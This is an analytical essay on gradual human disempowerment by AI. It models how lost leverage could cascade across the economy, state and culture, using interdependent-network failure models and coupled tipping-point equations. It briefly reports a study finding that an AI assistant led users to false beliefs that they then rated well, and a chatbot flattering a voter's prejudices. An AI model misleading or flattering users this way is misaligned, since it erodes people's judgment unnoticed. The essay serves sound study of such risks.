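The midterms give better evidence of a negative coupling, in which people use one form of leverage to resist a loss of another. Anger about data centers helped Democrats win, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted that day, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). AI companies need land and permits, so towns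 have something to withhold. It is less clear how far this leverage reaches. Data centers are large and have visible local costs, and a company that one town turns away can try the next. A welfare office can hand its decisions to software without a building permit, so a town can't block that change in the same way.

Campaigns are only part of the link. Kulveit and colleagues give the historical example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both state policy and public attitudes. They also note that companies with large investments in advanced AI own most of the biggest social media sites. Politicians may also favor a rich industry that does no lobbying if their constituents' prosperity depends on it. This effect would grow stronger as AI's share of the economy grows, and it would not show up in any tally of campaign money.

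### Does the spiral start in culture?

*Memetic Capture*, a June 2026 paper, begins its chain of causes with culture, which it calls "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral". It argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but a change in what they want feels like a change of mind, so they have no reason to resist it.

But the paper's chain leads back to culture, and a closed loop has no first link, so the chain alone can't establish that culture has priority. One way to test that claim is to delete culture from the map and see whether a loop remains. One does, because companies can use their wealth to weaken regulation, and weaker regulation can make them wealthier, without anyone's values changing.

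Culture could still be the most important starting point if its links to the other institutions were unusually strong. The most important link runs from media and AI advice to voting, but the evidence for it is among the weakest on the map. *Memetic Capture* supports it only with the 2014 work mentioned earlier. Kulveit and colleagues make the undisputed point that public opinion shapes votes but give no figures for AI's part in it. Sharma and colleagues found some distorted beliefs among Claude's users but didn't track how those users voted. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a chatbot may weaken a voter's influence by flattering her prejudices or strengthen it by explaining a misleading advertisement.

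*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives an alternative to the culture-first account, set around 2049. In it, governments attend to visible emergencies and neglect slow erosion, which affects the economy, politics and culture at the same time. The damage also spreads from one domain to the others. A modeler would have to separate these claims, since the first describes a common cause and the second a cascade. The passage includes no measurements for either, so it shows that culture-first is one of several possible accounts but does not refute it.

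The point about concealment is more useful than the claim about where the spiral starts. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave good ratings to conversations that had led them to believe something false, as one would expect if people don't notice this kind of loss. In a model, concealment would lengthen the delay on the negative couplings, because people don't protest or vote about a loss they haven't noticed. The data-center votes fit this reading, since voters resisted where the harm was economic and easy to see. Culture may therefore influence how late people react, even if the losses begin in the economy.

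### Redistribution and the shifted burden

Law is the state's most direct link to the economy. Governments decide which contracts courts will enforce, who may own what and how much tax each party pays, and a new rule can take effect within months. This link can strengthen or weaken human control of the economy, depending on whose wishes the state is following. For example, a parliament can require a human decision in every dismissal case, or abolish that requirement.

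Redistribution is harder to map because one policy creates two couplings with opposite signs. Suppose people in a country earn 100 billion crowns a year and pay 30 percent of it in tax. Companies pay another 10 billion in tax, which gives the state 40 billion for public services. AI then reduces people's pay to 40 billion, and the state taxes AI profits to make up exactly what people have lost.

| Billions of crowns a year | Before | After |
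|---|---|---|
| People's pay | 100 | 40 |
| Tax on that pay | 30 | 12 |
| State payments to people | 0 | 42 |
| Income people can spend | 70 | 70 |
| Tax on companies | 10 | 70 |
| Share of state revenue from people's pay | 75% | 15% |

People can spend as much as before, so they keep their influence as consumers. This is the negative coupling, in which a loss of pay triggers a repair. But 60 percent of their income now comes from the state, so a government could cut their income by 30 percent by halving the payments. Before, a cut that large would have required raising the tax on pay from 30 to 51 percent, and workers could have gone on strike. Taxes on their pay now provide only 15 percent of the state's revenue. If people later lose influence over the state, they will now lose income too, through a positive coupling that the repair created.

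Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, and they stress that the state gains economic leverage over people as well as losing its dependence on them. The model needs separate entries for the two couplings because their delays differ. The payments help within months, while people's dependence on the state does harm only if the state stops responding, perhaps decades later. A modeler who adds the two together will get a reassuring total for the first years and no warning of the possible later harm.

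It is unclear how serious this dependence is. Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments, and politicians are notoriously afraid to cut them. People who depend on a payment can defend it fiercely, provided their votes still count. The findings in *Accountability and taxation* are less encouraging, because payments from AI profits would break the connection between work, tax and the demand for accountability. One alternative is to give everyone shares in AI companies and tax the dividends. People would then hold the money before the state taxed it, but they still would not have earned it by working, and the experiment found higher demand for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it before tax.

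The burden can also move on from the state. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens' culture and thereby gains power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would guard against that, but would also expose the government more to whatever is shaping public opinion.

### Shared AI suppliers

Some apparent links between institutions may be due to a shared cause. Suppose a bank, a welfare office and a newspaper's comment section all use the same company's AI model. In March the company releases a version that gives more persuasive arguments for its recommendations, and staff overrule it half as often. The bank installs the update in April, the welfare office in July and the newspaper in October. Someone who looked only at when human influence fell at each institution might wrongly infer one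 link from the bank to the welfare office and another from the welfare office to the newspaper.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe how a single fault can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once if many institutions rely on one model. Buying from different suppliers gives only partial protection, because models with similar designs and training data can fail in similar ways. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how concentrated the supply of models is. They criticize the EU's AI Act for identifying risky models mainly by how much computation went into training them, which can miss a smaller model that important infrastructure depends on. This suggests that a map of couplings should record how many institutions rely on each model, since that matters more than the model's size.

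To help distinguish spread from a common cause, the map should show a shared supplier as a separate node with an arrow to each customer, and list every institution's supplier and the dates of its updates. An institution that buys elsewhere, or that delayed an update, then serves as a rough comparison, although separating the two properly takes statistical tests. The supplier can also take part in actual spread, because every new customer adds to its profits and it can spend those profits on politics. The same company may then be a common cause of losses of control in three institutions and part of a loop that leads to a fourth.

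### The links compared

The table grades evidence as "strong" if it includes an experiment or a comparable design in a real institution, "disputed" if it consists of statistical comparisons or election results that can be interpreted in several ways, and "argument" if it rests on cases and reasoning. A positive sign means that a loss of control in one institution causes a loss in another. The power to amplify is a judgment about what a link would do if AI replaced most human work, and it depends heavily on whether the link is part of a closed loop. The strengths of the links in a loop multiply, as a coupling matrix shows, so one weak link can keep losses from growing around an otherwise strong loop. The best-measured links were studied mostly in poor countries, in settings where AI plays no part, and the links most likely to amplify a loss have hardly been measured.

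| Link | Sign | Delay | Evidence | Power to amplify | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people's taxes → political representation | Positive | Months for demands, years for governments | Strong for demands (Weigel), disputed for whole countries | Medium, high if the state collects AI profits | Yes, through state payments |
| Representation → willingness to pay tax | Differs by party | Not established | Strong, with no average effect (Grieco and colleagues) | Low | Not on average |
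| Bargaining power at work → political power | Positive | Decades | Argument | High | Yes, through labor law |
| Company wealth → lawmaking and media | Mostly positive | One election to decades | Disputed for campaigns, argument for the rest | High | Yes, through regulation |
| Visible harm from AI companies → votes against them | Negative | Months | Disputed | Dampens | Yes, a restraining loop |
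| Media and AI advice → voting | Uncertain | Unknown | Argument | Unknown, possibly high | Yes, through regulation |
| Law → economy | Either | Months to years | Argument | High in either direction | Yes, with company wealth |
| Lost pay → state payments that restore income | Negative | Months | Argument | Dampens | Yes, a restraining loop |
| Lost influence over the state → lower incomes, once people depend on payments | Positive | Years to decades | Argument | High | Yes, through tax dependence |
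| Shared AI supplier → several institutions | Common cause, not a coupling | Depends on update dates | Argument (Hacker and colleagues) | Makes the first loss larger | Only if the supplier's profits buy influence |

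## Modeling spread as failure in linked networks

A map of couplings shows where a loss of leverage could travel, but not whether the loss would fade or grow as it passes back and forth. Since about 2010, physicists have studied a similar problem in pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. In the model they started from, which can be solved exactly, two linked networks collapse completely after damage that either would survive alone. Applying that result to institutions requires knowing which assumptions produce it.

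### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2010) describes two networks, A and B, with the same very large number of nodes. Connectivity links join nodes at random within each network. Dependence links pair each node in A with exactly one node in B, and if either node in a pair fails, the other fails too.

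A node also has to belong to its network's main cluster, the one connected group that contains a sizable share of all the nodes. The idea is that a power station cut off from the rest of the grid is no use to anyone. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Remove a random share of A's nodes. Their partners in B fail with them.
2. Some of A's remaining nodes have lost their connection to A's main cluster. They fail, and so do their partners in B.
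3. B's connectivity links run differently from A's, so these failures cut off a different set of nodes from B's main cluster. Those nodes fail, along with their partners in A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round causes no new failures.

What remains is the mutual giant component, the large set of nodes that stays connected in both networks at once. It may be empty.

### Calculating what survives

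Let p be the share of nodes left after the first removal. If a random share y of network A's nodes is left, P_A(y) is the fraction of those nodes that belong to A's main cluster. P_B(y) is the same fraction for network B.

The first round is easy, because the removal is random. Later rounds look harder, because the nodes that fail are the ones that happened to be cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues solve this by using the fact that the two networks have independent connectivity links. A node's position in B therefore has nothing to do with its position in A, and B's failures do the same damage to A as a larger random removal at the start would have done. When the cascade stops, the effective share left in A (y) and the effective share left in B (x) no longer change, and they satisfy two equations:

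x = p·P_A(y)

y = p·P_B(x)

The second equation means A's nodes must survive the initial removal and have partners that stay connected in B. The first means the same with the networks swapped. The mutual giant component contains a share x·y/p of all nodes.

Suppose both networks are purely random, with an average of four connectivity links per node. Let f be the fraction of the remaining nodes that lie outside the main cluster. Then f = exp(−4y(1−f)). The two networks are alike, so x = y = p(1−f). Substituting for y gives f = exp(−4p(1−f)²), and the share of nodes that survive is p(1−f)².

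If p is large, this equation has a solution with f well below 1. As p falls, the curves for the two sides of the equation move apart until they touch at only one point. Below that value of p, the only solution is f = 1, which means nothing survives. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review with the same title as the preprint, gives the touching point as f ≈ 0.2847. The threshold is p = 1/(8f(1−f)), or about 0.614. For any other average number of links k, the threshold is 2.4554/k.

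A single random network keeps a main cluster until p drops to 1/k, which is 0.25 here, meaning that 75 percent of its nodes are gone. The linked pair collapses when about 39 percent are gone. The table, calculated from these equations, compares the two.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
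| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

At the threshold itself, about 31 percent of the nodes still hold together. Removing slightly more destroys all of them.

### Why the collapse is sudden

In a single network with four links per node, the main cluster can shrink gradually to nothing, from a quarter of the nodes to a tenth to a fiftieth. The linked pair can't shrink this way, because a very small cluster in one network would leave too few working partners to hold the other together. If x falls below a quarter, B has no main cluster, so P_B(x) is zero, which makes y zero and then x zero. No small mutual giant component can therefore exist, and the pair has to drop from 31 percent straight to nothing.

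The cascade can be slow even though the final result jumps. Suppose someone removes 40 percent of the nodes, slightly more than the pair of networks can withstand. After each of the first five rounds, the share still working is 53, 43, 39, 36 and 34 percent. The next five rounds bring it to 33, 31, 30, 28 and 27 percent, a loss of about one and a half points per round. Over the last five rounds, it falls to 25, 22, 18, 11 and finally 0 percent.

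In the eighth round, the network is still at risk of collapse, even though losses have slowed to a fraction of their earlier rate and an observer might conclude that the worst is over. During this plateau, each failure causes about one further failure. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) compares the process to a population in which each generation barely replaces itself. The cascade may die out by chance, as such a population can, but if it survives the plateau, the network collapses. A small repair during the plateau might be enough to stop the cascade, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020).

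The model also separates a common cause, represented by the initial removal of nodes, from the spread that follows. If 30 percent of the nodes are removed, the pair loses 44 percent in total. Of those 44 points, 30 are the initial removal, 5 would have been cut off even in a single network, and 9 are due to the dependence links. If 39 percent are removed, the pair loses 100 percent, of which 39 points are the initial removal, 7 would have been cut off in a single network, and 54 are due to the dependence links. The same links cause about a fifth of the loss in the first case and more than half in the second. If institutions behaved like this, finding little spread under mild pressure from AI would not show that heavier pressure would also cause little spread.

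### When hubs stop protecting the system

Many real networks have hubs, which are nodes with far more links than most. In a single network, hubs protect against random damage because they are so few that random removals seldom hit them, and the remaining hubs keep the rest of the network connected. Some networks with very large hubs can lose almost all their nodes at random and still have a main cluster.

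Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for linked pairs of networks. They compared networks that all averaged four links per node but differed in how evenly those links were distributed, and the most uneven ones collapsed after the fewest removals. One reason is that each hub gets its partner at random. Most nodes have few links, so the partner probably has few, and if it loses them, both it and the hub fail. For example, a finance ministry might deal with hundreds of public bodies but rely on one small statistics office, which makes the ministry as vulnerable as the office. The other reason is that, to keep the average at four, every hub with a hundred links has to be balanced by many nodes with only one or two, which are easy to cut off.

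This result depends on the random pairing. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (2010) points out that hubs in real systems are more likely to depend on other hubs, and that this can make the pair of networks much more robust. A modeler should therefore find out what the most central institutions rely on before deciding whether they make the system more or less robust.

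According to *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015), collapse is gradual if the two networks share enough connectivity links, and abrupt if most of their links differ. Suppose the ministries that work closely together also rely on companies that work closely together. A group of ministries cut off from the rest would then depend on a group of companies that was already cut off, so the second network would add little new damage. The review *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019) reports that the transition to collapse is generally not abrupt in networks that are correlated with each other or laid out in space, and can even be smoother than in a single network.

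### Partial dependence

In most real linked networks, only some nodes in each network depend on the other. A server with its own generator, for example, keeps running when the local power station fails. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models this partial dependence.

With enough independent nodes, the networks no longer collapse suddenly. If every node in B depends on A, and the two random networks have the same number of links, the collapse is sudden only when more than about 21 percent of A's nodes depend on B. Below that level, B shrinks gradually to nothing. For networks with four links per node, the formulas in the paper imply that at this threshold B disappears once 54 percent of A's nodes have been removed, while a fifth of A's nodes are still connected.

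Weakly dependent networks decline smoothly, but failures still pass back and forth between them repeatedly. A gradual loss of leverage across several institutions could therefore still be spreading from one to another.

The 21 percent figure depends on how the nodes are arranged, so it can't serve as a safety limit. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) placed the nodes on square grids, with links only between neighbors, and paired dependent nodes at random across the whole grid. In that arrangement, any share of dependent nodes above zero made the collapse abrupt.

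### How far dependence reaches

*Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) also used two square grids, but limited how far apart two partners could be. When partners sat in the same place, the two grids behaved like a single grid and collapsed once about 41 percent of the nodes were gone. They were weakest when partners could be up to about eight steps apart, collapsing at 26 percent. With no limit on distance, they collapsed at 32 percent.

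Dependence links of intermediate length are the worst because they make holes in the grid grow. Random removals leave some areas sparser than others, and eventually one of these areas fails completely, leaving a hole. If the links are very short, most of the resulting failures fall inside the hole, where they do no further harm. If the links are very long, the failures scatter across the whole grid. If the links are about as long as the hole, the failures fall just beyond its edge, so the hole expands and can spread across the whole grid.

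*Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes a more worrying case, in which the networks look stable but a hole left by failed nodes will spread through all of them if it is above a certain size. That size doesn't grow with the network, so in a large enough network, damage to a tiny share of the nodes is enough if they are all in one place.

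The same researchers tested such predictions on two thin layers of superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough, because nobody can deliberately break a national power grid for an experiment. Each layer lost this property gradually when it warmed up on its own, but both lost it abruptly at the same temperature when heat could pass between them. The experiment shows that mutual dependence can turn a gradual change into a sudden one in a real object. The layers also showed hysteresis, meaning that they recovered at a different temperature from the one at which they had failed.

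Long links may not always be dangerous, according to a further study of superconductors from October 2026. In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) simulated heat that weakens as it spreads. Distant parts of the material therefore affected one another only slightly, and long-range dependence could help the layers stay superconducting as they warmed. In the grid model, by contrast, a dependence link is equally strong at any length. Recovery could also spread in the simulated material, because a part that stopped giving off heat helped its neighbors to cool, whereas a failed node in the original network model never recovers.

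Distance between institutions could mean geographical distance or the number of steps between, say, a village council and a national regulator. Influence probably weakens with either kind of distance, so a modeler who gives every link its full strength may overstate how far a loss of human control would spread.

### Links that share a load

A link can also relieve pressure on a network. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load as grains of sand that fall on random nodes. A node with too much sand topples and passes one grain to each neighbor, which may then topple too. Most of the resulting avalanches are small, but a few are enormous.

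In simulations of two networks with 2,000 nodes each, the researchers varied the share of nodes that had a link to the other network. As this share rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, the chance that an avalanche would topple more than half of a given network fell by 70 percent, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load. Above that share, large avalanches became more common again, because load returned more easily from the other network and each added link raised the total load that the two networks could carry, and therefore drop.

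Adding links between the networks made the largest avalanches across the pair grow, even while each network was becoming safer by its own measure. The extra capacity explains most of this growth, because the effect was much weaker when the researchers moved existing links instead of adding new ones. The best number of links also differed between unequal networks. A network with three internal links per node did best when about 5 percent of nodes had links to the other network, while a partner with four did best at about 30 percent.

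Complete isolation gave a network the fewest small avalanches but made large ones more likely. An institution that judged its links by the everyday problems they caused might therefore cut the links that protect it in a crisis.

This model is closer to the shifted burden than the Buldyrev model is, since state payments that replace lost wages move a load from the economy to the state. Some capacity to shift load is useful, but there is a danger if the state must also make up for failing newspapers, schools and unions while its own ability to respond is shrinking. The comparison is loose because grains of sand in the model are identical and any node can hold them, whereas a tax office that can replace lost income can't replace a trusted local newspaper.

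### The Polish power grid

The most direct challenge to the Buldyrev model came from engineers who tested it against the kind of system that inspired it, a power grid linked to a communication network. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. To represent the communication network, they copied the grid and rewired a tenth of the copy's links. They could then link any share of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the copy.

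The simulation followed the physics of electricity. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn, sometimes hundreds of miles away. A control center in the communication network takes measurements once a minute from every node it can reach. It then works out which power plants and customers to cut back so that the remaining lines don't overload.

The team compared three versions, which differ in how failures cross between the networks:

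- In the ideal version, communication equipment has reliable batteries and keeps working during a power failure.
- In the intermediate version, a communication node may fail if its area loses power. An area that has lost half its power supply has a 50 percent chance of losing communication.
- In the vulnerable version, the loss of a communication node also shuts down the power plants and customers at the same place.

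In the preprint *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), the researchers knocked out 5 percent of the grid's nodes at random, 1,000 times for each setting, and counted how often the grid could still meet at least half of the demand for power. In the ideal and intermediate versions, every increase in coupling made the grid more robust. Coupling did harm only in the vulnerable version, and the harm was slight when measured by the average amount of power still delivered. When the team ran the Buldyrev model on the same networks, more coupling always made them less robust.

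The results differ because of what the links carry. In the Buldyrev model, a dependence link can only transmit failure, so having no links is always safest. The links in the Polish simulation also carry control signals that stop failures from spreading. Korkali and colleagues stress that their results come from simplified simulations and that a particular grid could behave differently. Still, they show that coupling networks isn't always harmful, even for power grids.

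The blackout that cut off power across Italy on September 28, 2003 had seemed to support the original model. Havlin and colleagues use it as their illustration, with maps that show failures jumping between power stations and servers. Korkali and colleagues give a different account, in which communication problems reportedly hampered repairs and so made the blackout longer, rather than making it spread further. Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, have since conceded that the model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, and they write that the original paper mentioned these only as an illustration. A piece of a grid doesn't need the main cluster to work, and engineers sometimes split a grid into islands on purpose to stop a cascade.

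### From power stations to institutions

A modeler could apply the model to human leverage, although several of its rules fit badly. Network A might be several thousand public offices, and network B the newspapers, unions, employers and associations that help people influence those offices. A node would fail when people lose their leverage over it. The dependence links would represent couplings, and the initial removal would be the share of institutions in which AI directly replaces people.

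The most serious mismatch is that a failed node in these models stops working, while the hypothetical disability agency kept deciding claims after its staff had lost most of their influence over the results. The loss of influence spreads from the agency through the link that carries explanations, but not through the one that carries money. Landlords and shops that depend on the agency's payments would notice nothing. But if an ombudsman used to ask caseworkers why they had refused a claim, she can no longer get a useful answer, so claimants lose some of their leverage over her office's work too.

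The Polish simulation is a better analogy. When a grid node in the ideal or intermediate version loses its communication link, it keeps producing or using power, but nobody at the control center can monitor or control it. A model of institutions also needs to track separately whether each node works and whether people control it. Cascades would then be narrower than in the Buldyrev model, because many links carry only goods or money, but they would also be harder to notice, because the affected institutions would keep working.

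The rule about the main cluster is also doubtful. A village council can answer to its residents even if it has lost touch with every other public body. A local court is a harder case, since its rulings mean little if the police ignore them. Dropping the rule can change the prediction. Valdez and colleagues describe models in which small disconnected groups keep working, and collapse in these models tends to be gradual. Before predicting a sudden collapse of human leverage, a modeler would need evidence that isolated institutions stop answering to people.

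Dependence in the model is also all or nothing, so a node's failure always destroys its partner. The link measured in the Kananga tax campaign was far weaker than that. The model also can't represent a negative coupling, such as the one in which voters turned against data centers. It therefore can't help settle whether the links between institutions do people more harm than good.

The Polish result doesn't show that more coupling generally helps, either, because its simulated control center always acts to keep the power on and always finds the best available way to do so. A parliament linked to thousands of agencies could use those links to restore people's influence over them, or to require them all to buy the same software. More coupling helps only if whoever sends the signals wants to protect people's influence and is still able to.

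Another problem is that the solution is exact only for an infinite number of nodes, and in smaller networks the threshold blurs. Suppose there are 100 institutions and each has a 39 percent chance of a direct hit. The number hit will typically vary between about 34 and 44, so chance alone could put the system on either side of the threshold. If the only nodes are the economy, the state and culture, three is too few for the idea of a main cluster to have any meaning.

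Researchers applying such models to social links have had similar trouble. *Interdependency and cascading failures in co-patenting and shareholding interfirm networks* (2024) examined companies that own shares in one another. The usual power-grid models, in which a failed part sends its load to others, did not seem to fit, so the study built a probabilistic model instead. *Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) reviews applications from infrastructure to finance and neuroscience, and lists "genuinely predictive models" among the things the field still needs.

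A modeler with data on thousands of separate courts, agencies, companies and newspapers could adapt a network model by giving each node the two conditions, letting links vary in strength and sign, and allowing nodes to recover. A modeler with data only on whole institutions would do better to give each one a single variable and ask when it tips.

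## Modeling spread as linked tipping points

A modeler with only one number for each institution can still study when each one tips and whether its fall tips the next. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2018) describes a simple model for this, in which a jump in one institution changes how much pressure the next can bear. If influence runs in only one direction, the equations have exact solutions, which show that a loss of leverage could skip one institution and tip the one after it.

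### One institution, two resting points

Let x stand for how much leverage people have lost over the economy. A value near −1 means that they have kept it, and a value near +1 means that they have lost it. Let a stand for the outside pressure on the economy to do without people, for example because AI costs less than workers. The speed at which x changes is then

dx/dt = −x³ + x + a

The middle term makes a change reinforce itself. When an employer starts to ignore its staff, for instance, the people most likely to object may leave, and the rest become easier to ignore. The cubed term is weak near zero and strong farther out, so it eventually stops the change. Without outside pressure, the two terms cancel at −1 and +1. These are the economy's two stable states, and after a small disturbance it returns to the one it was in. The terms also cancel at 0, but there any small disturbance sends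 the economy toward −1 or +1.

| Pressure (a) | Resting point if people still have leverage | Resting point if they have lost it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.385 | −1.155 | 0.577, about to jump back |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.385 | −0.577, about to jump | 1.155 |

As pressure rises from zero to 0.385 (exactly 2√3/9), the resting point of x rises from −1 to −0.577. That resting point then disappears, and x jumps to 1.155.

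Lowering the pressure back to 0.3, or even to zero, doesn't restore people's leverage. The economy returns only when the pressure falls to −0.385, an effect called hysteresis. If zero pressure means that AI has no cost advantage over people, then removing that advantage isn't enough. A government would have to make the pressure negative, perhaps by subsidizing human work or requiring human decisions, until the economy jumped back.

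### From the economy to the state

Let y measure the loss of leverage over the state and b the pressure on the state itself. The economy affects the state through a link of strength σ:

dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + σx

The state tips when b and σx together reach 0.385, so its tipping point is 0.385 − σx. Suppose σ is 0.2. Just before the economy tips, x is −0.577 and the state's tipping point is 0.500, so the economy is still protecting the state. Then x jumps to 1.155, and the state's tipping point falls to 0.154. A state under a pressure of 0.3 was safe before the jump but now tips too, although the pressure on it hasn't changed, and y rises from −0.89 to 1.20.

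Even if people regained all their leverage over the economy, returning x to −1, this state would not recover, because its own pressure is still 0.3 and would have to fall below −0.185.

Any state with a pressure between 0.154 and 0.500 tips together with the economy. This range is about 1.73σ wide, so doubling the strength of the link doubles the width. A state below the range does not tip with the economy, but its tipping point becomes much lower, and it may tip later if the pressure on it keeps rising. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) studies such patterns in pairs of linked systems. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the three patterns under the names that climate scientists use. In a domino cascade, the first system's tipping causes the second to tip. In a two-phase cascade, the second system needs further pressure before it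 tips, and in a joint cascade both systems tip at once.

The same equations show why spread is hard to tell from a common cause unless the pressure on the institutions is uneven. If AI puts equal pressure on the economy and the state, both tip when that pressure reaches 0.385, with or without the link, so the two histories look nearly identical. If the state is under only half as much pressure as the economy, the link makes it tip right after the economy, when the pressure on the state is only 0.19. Without the link, the state doesn't tip until the pressure on the economy has doubled to 0.77.

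### How a loss can skip an institution

Now add culture, with its own pressure c and a link of the same strength from the state:

dz/dt = −z³ + z + c + σy

Culture's tipping point is 0.385 − σy. The table compares two states when the economy tips, one under a pressure of 0.3 and the other under 0.1.

| | State at b = 0.3 | State at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| y before the economy tips | −0.89 | −1.01 |
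| y afterward | 1.20 | −0.75 |
| Culture's tipping point before | 0.563 | 0.586 |
| Culture's tipping point afterward | 0.145 | 0.534 |
| Culture at c = 0.3 | Tips | Holds |
| Culture at c = 0.55 | Tips | Tips |

The state at 0.3 tips and passes the cascade on in the ordinary way. The state at 0.1 does not tip, because its pressure is below 0.154, but it shifts from −1.01 to −0.75. That small shift lowers culture's tipping point from 0.586 to 0.534, so a culture at 0.55 tips even though the state did not. Brummitt and colleagues call this a hop.

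In society, a hop might begin when firms stop needing most of their workers. Elections still change policy, but the government is short of tax revenue and cuts its support for public broadcasting and local newspapers. The cut is a minor change for the government, but the newspapers were already close to failing.

Anyone who watches only the institution next in line will misread a hop. In the example, an official who sees that the state has not tipped after the economy did may conclude that the spread has stopped. The state's resting point moves only about an eighth as much as it would in a cascade, so she may not notice the change. To see the danger, she would have to know how close culture was to its tipping point. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that watching a system's large, central members can mislead in the same way. Hundreds of small American banks failed after the financial crisis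 of 2008, but few large ones did, and the researchers think small changes at the large banks may have been enough to make the small ones fail.

The linked networks of the previous section can't produce a hop, because a node there either works or has failed, and a hop requires an institution that can pass on a weak push as well as a strong one. A hop also requires a coincidence, because with the state at 0.1, culture tips by a hop only if its pressure is between 0.534 and 0.586. The cascade tips culture at any pressure between 0.145 and 0.563, a range eight times as wide. A sequence that looks like a hop may also have a simpler explanation, such as a direct link from the economy to culture that the modeler left out. Brummitt and colleagues found possible hops in the Arab Spring protests but call that evidence circumstantial.

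### Speed and delay

In the chain so far, each institution reaches its new resting point before the pressure on it changes again, but real institutions adjust at very different speeds.

Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, studied two systems with different speeds, in which the first influences the second. They raised the pressure on the first system from zero to twice its tipping point, so that it always tipped. The outcome for the second depended on the strength of the link:

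- With a weak link, below about 0.51 in their units, only the first system tipped.
- With a slightly stronger link, the second tipped after the first had finished.
- With a stronger link still, a fast second system started and finished its jump while the first was still jumping. A slow one started in time but finished later.
- With a very strong link, the second system tipped before the first.

The last outcome can mislead an observer, and it also occurs in the chain from the economy to the state. Suppose the state's own pressure is 0.55 and σ is again 0.2. When the pressure on the economy reaches 0.26, x has risen from −1 to about −0.83, which is enough to tip the state. The economy doesn't tip until the pressure on it reaches 0.385. Someone who saw the state tip before the economy would naturally conclude that the state had caused the economy to tip, though in this model the state has no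 influence on the economy.

How fast an institution changes matters most when the pressure on it is temporary. A wave of layoffs might strain the state badly while firms are switching to AI, and less once new payments have replaced the lost wages. Suppose the total pressure on the state, including the economy's part, is 0.1 in normal times and rises to 0.5 during the switch, well above the tipping point of 0.385. y then takes about 4.6 units of time to reach the point of no return. If one unit is a year, the state can't recover from a switch that takes longer than 4.6 years. If the state changes four times as slowly, it has more than 18 years, so it would survive a ten-year switch.

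For such overshoots, Ritchie and colleagues cite an approximate rule that the highest peak a system can survive falls with the square of the time spent above the tipping point. A push that lasts twice as long can therefore rise only a quarter as far above the tipping point. The rule applies when the push is brief compared with the time the system takes to respond. It gives some support to emergency measures, since halving the length of a crisis may help more than halving its peak.

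Slowness also has a drawback, because an institution can be past its tipping point and still look healthy. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes chains in which the first part has collapsed and the second stays in its old condition for a very long time before following. The delay is longest for an institution that has been pushed only slightly past its tipping point. If the pushes in the two examples arrived all at once, the culture that tips by a hop would take about three times as long to change as the state that tips in the cascade, even if both normally move at the same speed. During the delay, relatively quick action could still save the institution, as Hastings and colleagues note for coral reefs, provided the people in charge knew they had to act.

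### When early-warning signs fail

There may be a warning sign before an institution reaches a tipping point. As pressure rises, the institution takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. In the equation for the economy, x gets halfway back to its resting point in 0.35 units of time when there is no pressure, in 0.8 when the pressure is 0.3, and in 3.7 when it is 0.38. New disturbances then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. The variance of x, a measure of how widely it swings, is about ten times as large at a pressure of 0.38 as at zero if the disturbances themselves stay the same. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation.

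A modeler could measure how long an agency takes to resume listening to the public after a scandal, or how long unions take to regain members after a lost strike. Slower recovery could also show that loss of control is starting to spread from one institution to another. The state at 0.1 doesn't tip, but after the economy's jump it takes about three times as long to recover from a disturbance as before.

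Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, tested how well such signs predict tipping. They simulated systems with random disturbances 1,000 times, estimated the recovery rate from the data up to a given moment, and extended its trend forward. They then checked how well the forecasts separated 100 runs that tipped within a set period from 100 that did not.

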